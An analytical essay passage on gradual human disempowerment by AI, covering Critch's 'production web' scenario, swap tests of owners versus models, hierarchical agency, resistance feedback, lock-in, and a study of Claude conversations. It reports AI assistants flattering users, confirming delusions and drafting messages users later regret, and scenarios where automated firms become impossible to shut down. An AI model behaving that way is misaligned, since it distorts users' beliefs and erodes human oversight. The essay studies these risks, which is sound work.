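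He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Inside one firm, people argue about a design, and it could turn out in several ways. Over a century and a continent, military and economic competition eliminates many of the groups that reject useful technology. A religious community can choose to farm without tractors for generations if its neighbours leave it alone. An army can also choose to refuse rifles, but it may not survive its next war.

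This is a useful corrective to Law's preference for studying particular cases. Case studies are done at the scale where choice is easiest to see, and they tend to leave out firms that competition has already bankrupted, because researchers can't interview them.

A race can also look more compulsory than it is. Dotson (2015) drew on Dafoe's article to study how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and traced such beliefs partly to the constraints people live under. The small music company's owner who felt she had to use AI may have been right, or she may have been repeating what everyone around her said. To find out, someone would have to look for music companies that did without AI and see how they fared.

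### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) worked out the structural idea in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. Different people may take the lead, but somebody always does. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind.

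Critch's main story is much darker. Software companies build AI assistants that can do managers' work, and firms that don't use them fall behind. Soon a set of mostly automated firms in mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities trade chiefly with one another, forming what Critch calls the production web. The web sells people many cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that it harms consumers, which is the usual test in American competition law. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. It goes on to use up the farmland, water and air that people need but machines don't.

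Critch then retells the story with changes, but every version ends the same way. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the web instead of losing its business to digital currencies, as they did in the original, and countries with strict rules loosen them because their laxer neighbours are booming. Critch attributes the shared ending to a control loop, a process that corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Here the loop is competition, which removes slower ways of producing things, whoever uses them.

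He tells two shorter stories about war. In one, two countries' warning systems retaliate automatically, and a false alarm kills everyone. In the other, people watch the systems but have orders to retaliate whenever the screen shows an attack, so the false alarm has the same result. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't help if that person has no discretion. The executive who signs whatever a system recommends is in much the same position.

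Critch accepts that the disaster can be explained by what each agent did as well as by the competition between them, and he compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology. He wants both to make agents behave better, as the first account suggests, and to weaken competition, as the second suggests.

The stories are weak evidence because Critch made them up. They all end the same way because he chose that ending, so they illustrate a robust process without showing that this one exists. One reader who admired the post thought it assumed too readily that firms always adopt the most efficient method, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can object. Another reader thought that most of the danger did come from agents, and that the post distracted people from that danger.

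### Swapping the owner, then the model

Critch's idea is more useful as a test that we can apply to an arrangement in which people have lost influence. For example, the automated bank's customers have nobody to appeal to when it refuses them a loan. We can ask whether they would be any better off if somebody else owned the bank, and then whether they would be any better off if the original owner kept the bank but used a different AI model.

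| | A different model would change nothing | A different model would help the customers |
|---|---|---|
| **A different owner would change nothing** | Look at what surrounds the bank, such as its rivals, funders and regulators | The machine answer fits |
| **A different owner would help the customers** | The owner answer fits | Either remedy would work |

The result depends on which replacements we try. Replacing one pension fund with another will probably change nothing, but a cooperative that belonged to the borrowers might insist on an appeals desk. Two models that different companies trained in similar ways may share the same faults, so replacing one with the other may also change nothing. And if the owner and the model would each be enough to keep the customers out, replacing only one will make no difference, just as changing one vote would not change the outcome of an 11–0 decision.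 So if neither replacement changes the result, we should try both together before concluding that the surroundings are responsible.

Nobody can run this test on a whole economy, but some historical cases come close. MacKenzie and his colleagues found that fast trading took over the share market but not the government bond market, although the same machines were available to both. In France, the state owned both EDF and Renault, and Renault still prevailed. Someone who knew only the machines, or only the owners, would not have guessed the outcome in either case.

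ANT adds to the test the question of what makes the parts interchangeable. A bank can replace one lending model with another in an afternoon only if both models accept the same data and produce the same kind of score, and if its contract lets it leave the first supplier. Critch takes these conditions for granted, but people have to set them up and can refuse to. In ANT's terms, a replacement may also be a mediator, which changes the job it takes over. If a new model gave reasons for each refusal, for example, customers might start contesting the refusals.

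An analyst using ANT would also break "competitive pressure" into smaller parts. Latour complained about sociologists who blamed a hidden force without showing how it worked, and he would ask how the pressure reaches the bank. It might come through a website that ranks lenders by how quickly they decide, a loan agreement that requires the bank to cut costs, or a regulator's target. Somebody could change each of these. A good example from Critch's own story is the legal test that considers only harm to consumers. A proposal to amend that test is much easier to debate and enact than a proposal to reduce competition.

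### Agents made of agents

Sometimes neither the owner nor the model seems to matter, because a company may replace all its shareholders, staff and software over twenty years and still pursue market share in much the same way. Kulveit, the lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, calls the general pattern hierarchical agency. Companies contain departments and states contain citizens, and it can be useful to treat both the whole and its members as agents.

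He borrows his criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A group counts as an agent if we can predict its behavior better by treating it as having beliefs and goals of its own. Two people playing matching pennies don't meet this criterion. Each tries to win a coin from the other, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the pair as a whole has no goal.

Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that describes the whole and its members in the same terms but allows their beliefs and goals to differ. It should also cover goals that one level has about another, as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal. No such theory exists yet. He compares current knowledge to what people knew about conflict and cooperation before game theory, when that knowledge was scattered among generals, gamblers and moralists.

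Kulveit's proposal resembles ANT in describing large and small actors in the same vocabulary, but its agents need goals, so it leaves out the payroll system and the office lease. Latour would include them, since a company that couldn't pay anyone would soon stop pursuing market share. The proposal also depends on dividing society into levels, which Latour disliked. Like Sayes's version of ANT, it allows that the company itself may hold the power that people lose. But it would have misled anyone who used it to forecast the five days at OpenAI, when the best predictions came from asking what the staff, Microsoft and the directors each wanted.

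### What happens when people fight back

Critch's stories contain very little politics. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the same fault in scenarios of slow decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his summary, Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms to build up, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

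Jedlička objects that both scenarios use only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely. Real societies also have balancing feedback, because people organise against what is harming them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to demand rules protecting their work from AI. Jedlička thinks AI could divide societies between people whose living depends on it and people it has pushed aside, a break he calls a social singularity. This conflict might begin before the technology arrives, if enough people act as though it were inevitable.

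Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because people whom institutions no longer need have little leverage. By his own account, they also discuss revolution and assume that security forces with AI would contain it. His historical examples don't help his case much, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the side that put it down.

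A toy model shows how both sides could be right. Let x be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose that losses lead to further losses at a rate a, while resistance reverses them at a rate b that shrinks as people lose the means to resist:

rate of change of x = x × [a − b(1 − x)]

If b is larger than a, the two forces balance at x = 1 − a/b, which is 0.5 when a = 1 and b = 2. In that case, people will win back their influence if they have lost less than half of it and lose the rest if they have lost more. If b is smaller than a, resistance is always too weak to reverse the loss. So Jedlička could be right about the early stages and Kulveit and colleagues about the late ones, and a protest that would have succeeded in one decade could fail in the next. Nobody has measured a or b, and real politics has many more variables.

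### Where an arrangement can still be undone

Sociologists of technology can't supply those numbers, but they are good at finding out what depends on what. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for exactly this kind of help when they urged that social scientists and historians join the discussion of AI policy. For the bank, a map of dependence might look like this:

| Stage | Who decides on loans | What it would take to undo |
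|---|---|---|
| Advice | Loan officers, who see the AI system's recommendation | An instruction to ignore the recommendation |
| Spot checks | The AI system, while a few officers review a sample | Overtime and some new staff |
| Handover | The AI system alone | Months of hiring and training, with little lending in the meantime |
| Whole industry | AI systems at every bank, for customers who expect an answer in seconds | New rules for all banks, because a bank that slowed down alone would lose its customers |

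The swap test gives different results at different stages. A new owner who disliked automated lending could easily end it during the first two. By the last stage, the new owner would find ending it nearly as hard as the old one would, and only a regulator could help. Davidson and Duvenaud could therefore both be describing the same bank at different dates. A regulator could also use a map like this to decide when to act, which in this case is before the officers leave.

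Historians of technology call the last stage lock-in. Jedlička's example is the width of railway tracks, or gauge. Britain had a "gauge war" between rival widths until Parliament settled it in 1846, and the United States had more than twenty widths before the Civil War. Changing the gauge costs almost nothing before a railway is built, but once there are thousands of miles of track, it means relaying the track and altering the trains. Jedlička thinks some early decisions about AI will last in the same way, such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run or keep them on their own computers.

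The bank also has to maintain its ability to go back. Loan officers who never refuse a loan without the system's advice will lose the skill, as airline pilots lose practice at flying by hand. Somebody has to schedule that practice, pay for it and defend it against colleagues who see it as waste. Critch similarly suggests that AI developers learn from high-reliability organisations, which sociologists have studied since the 1980s. On aircraft carriers, a well-known case, crews land planes on a moving deck with few serious accidents, thanks to constant training and checking. Critch describes such routines as processes that, like the production web, don't depend on particular agents, but that have good results.

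A map of dependence shows what would happen if someone removed a part, but not whether anyone will. It also doesn't predict how quickly banks will move from one stage to the next, or set a threshold beyond which dependence becomes dangerous. STS scholars have rarely tried to provide such predictions or thresholds, since most of their best studies explain past events. Jedlička, who wants future scenarios to branch where people might resist, admits that he has no systematic procedure for constructing them. Someone deciding this year whether to allow automated lending will learn from such work what to watch, but not how much dependence is dangerous.

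### What people lose if they never had control alone

Distributed agency also makes disempowerment harder to define, because it leaves no clear baseline for measuring a loss of control. If people have always acted together with tools, firms and rules, then nobody ever had sole control of their life, and it is unclear what AI could take away. A loan officer in 1980, for example, already relied on credit files, a head office and a rule book.

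One reply is that people can lose a particular position in an arrangement even if they never controlled the whole. The loan officer couldn't set the bank's policy, but she could listen to a customer and reopen a file. If nobody can do that now, customers have lost something specific, and a historian could establish when they lost it. We can make such comparisons over time without assuming that anyone was ever independent.

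A different reply measures the loss against what people themselves value. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of how people use AI in practice, counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill isn't enough to count as disempowerment. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation still gets where she wants to go. Relying on an expert isn't enough either, because a doctor who controls a patient's treatment may use that control as the patient would wish.

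The study covered 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

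The ratings mostly concern the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion or write every message the user sends in a romance. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
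| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

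Measuring loss against people's own values answers the baseline problem best for users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me." People have always had help with love letters, from friends and from books of model letters, so the writing was never theirs alone. But these users still lost something, because the messages didn't say what they meant.

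The answer is weaker when nobody feels a loss. Most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy with Claude's encouragement went on believing in it. A researcher can check beliefs against the facts but has no such check for values, and the study found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. This may seldom happen, or people whose values have shifted may not notice. A follower of Latour would add that parents, books and television help form people's values, so it is hard to say which ones were authentic before people used the chatbot.

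If we ask instead whether people could still stop or refuse, most of these users lost very little, since they could close the window. The exceptions are people who said they couldn't get through the day without Claude. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance came from users who had no other support left or had rejected it. But the researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether anyone recovered a month later or measure disempowerment as a lasting loss.

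The study also has no comparison with life without AI. Friends, horoscopes and advice columns confirm people's suspicions too. Without knowing how often they mislead people, we can't tell whether a rate of 1 in 1,300 is an improvement. The rated potential for harm did rise from late 2024 to late 2025 in more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback. This provides a rough baseline, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed over the year.

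Low rates shouldn't reassure anyone about gradual disempowerment either. A citizen may understand her situation perfectly and act on her own values while her vote, labour and complaints count for less each year, and the study would find nothing wrong with her conversations. The study itself makes this distinction, describing the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural than anything it measured.

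One of its findings bears on structural risk. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If companies train their models on such ratings, and users move to whichever assistant pleases them most, every company has a reason to build one that flatters. Replacing one company or model with another would then make little difference. But the researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, which were written to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. So users seem to reward this behaviour, at least in the short term, but the preference model did not favour it in this test.
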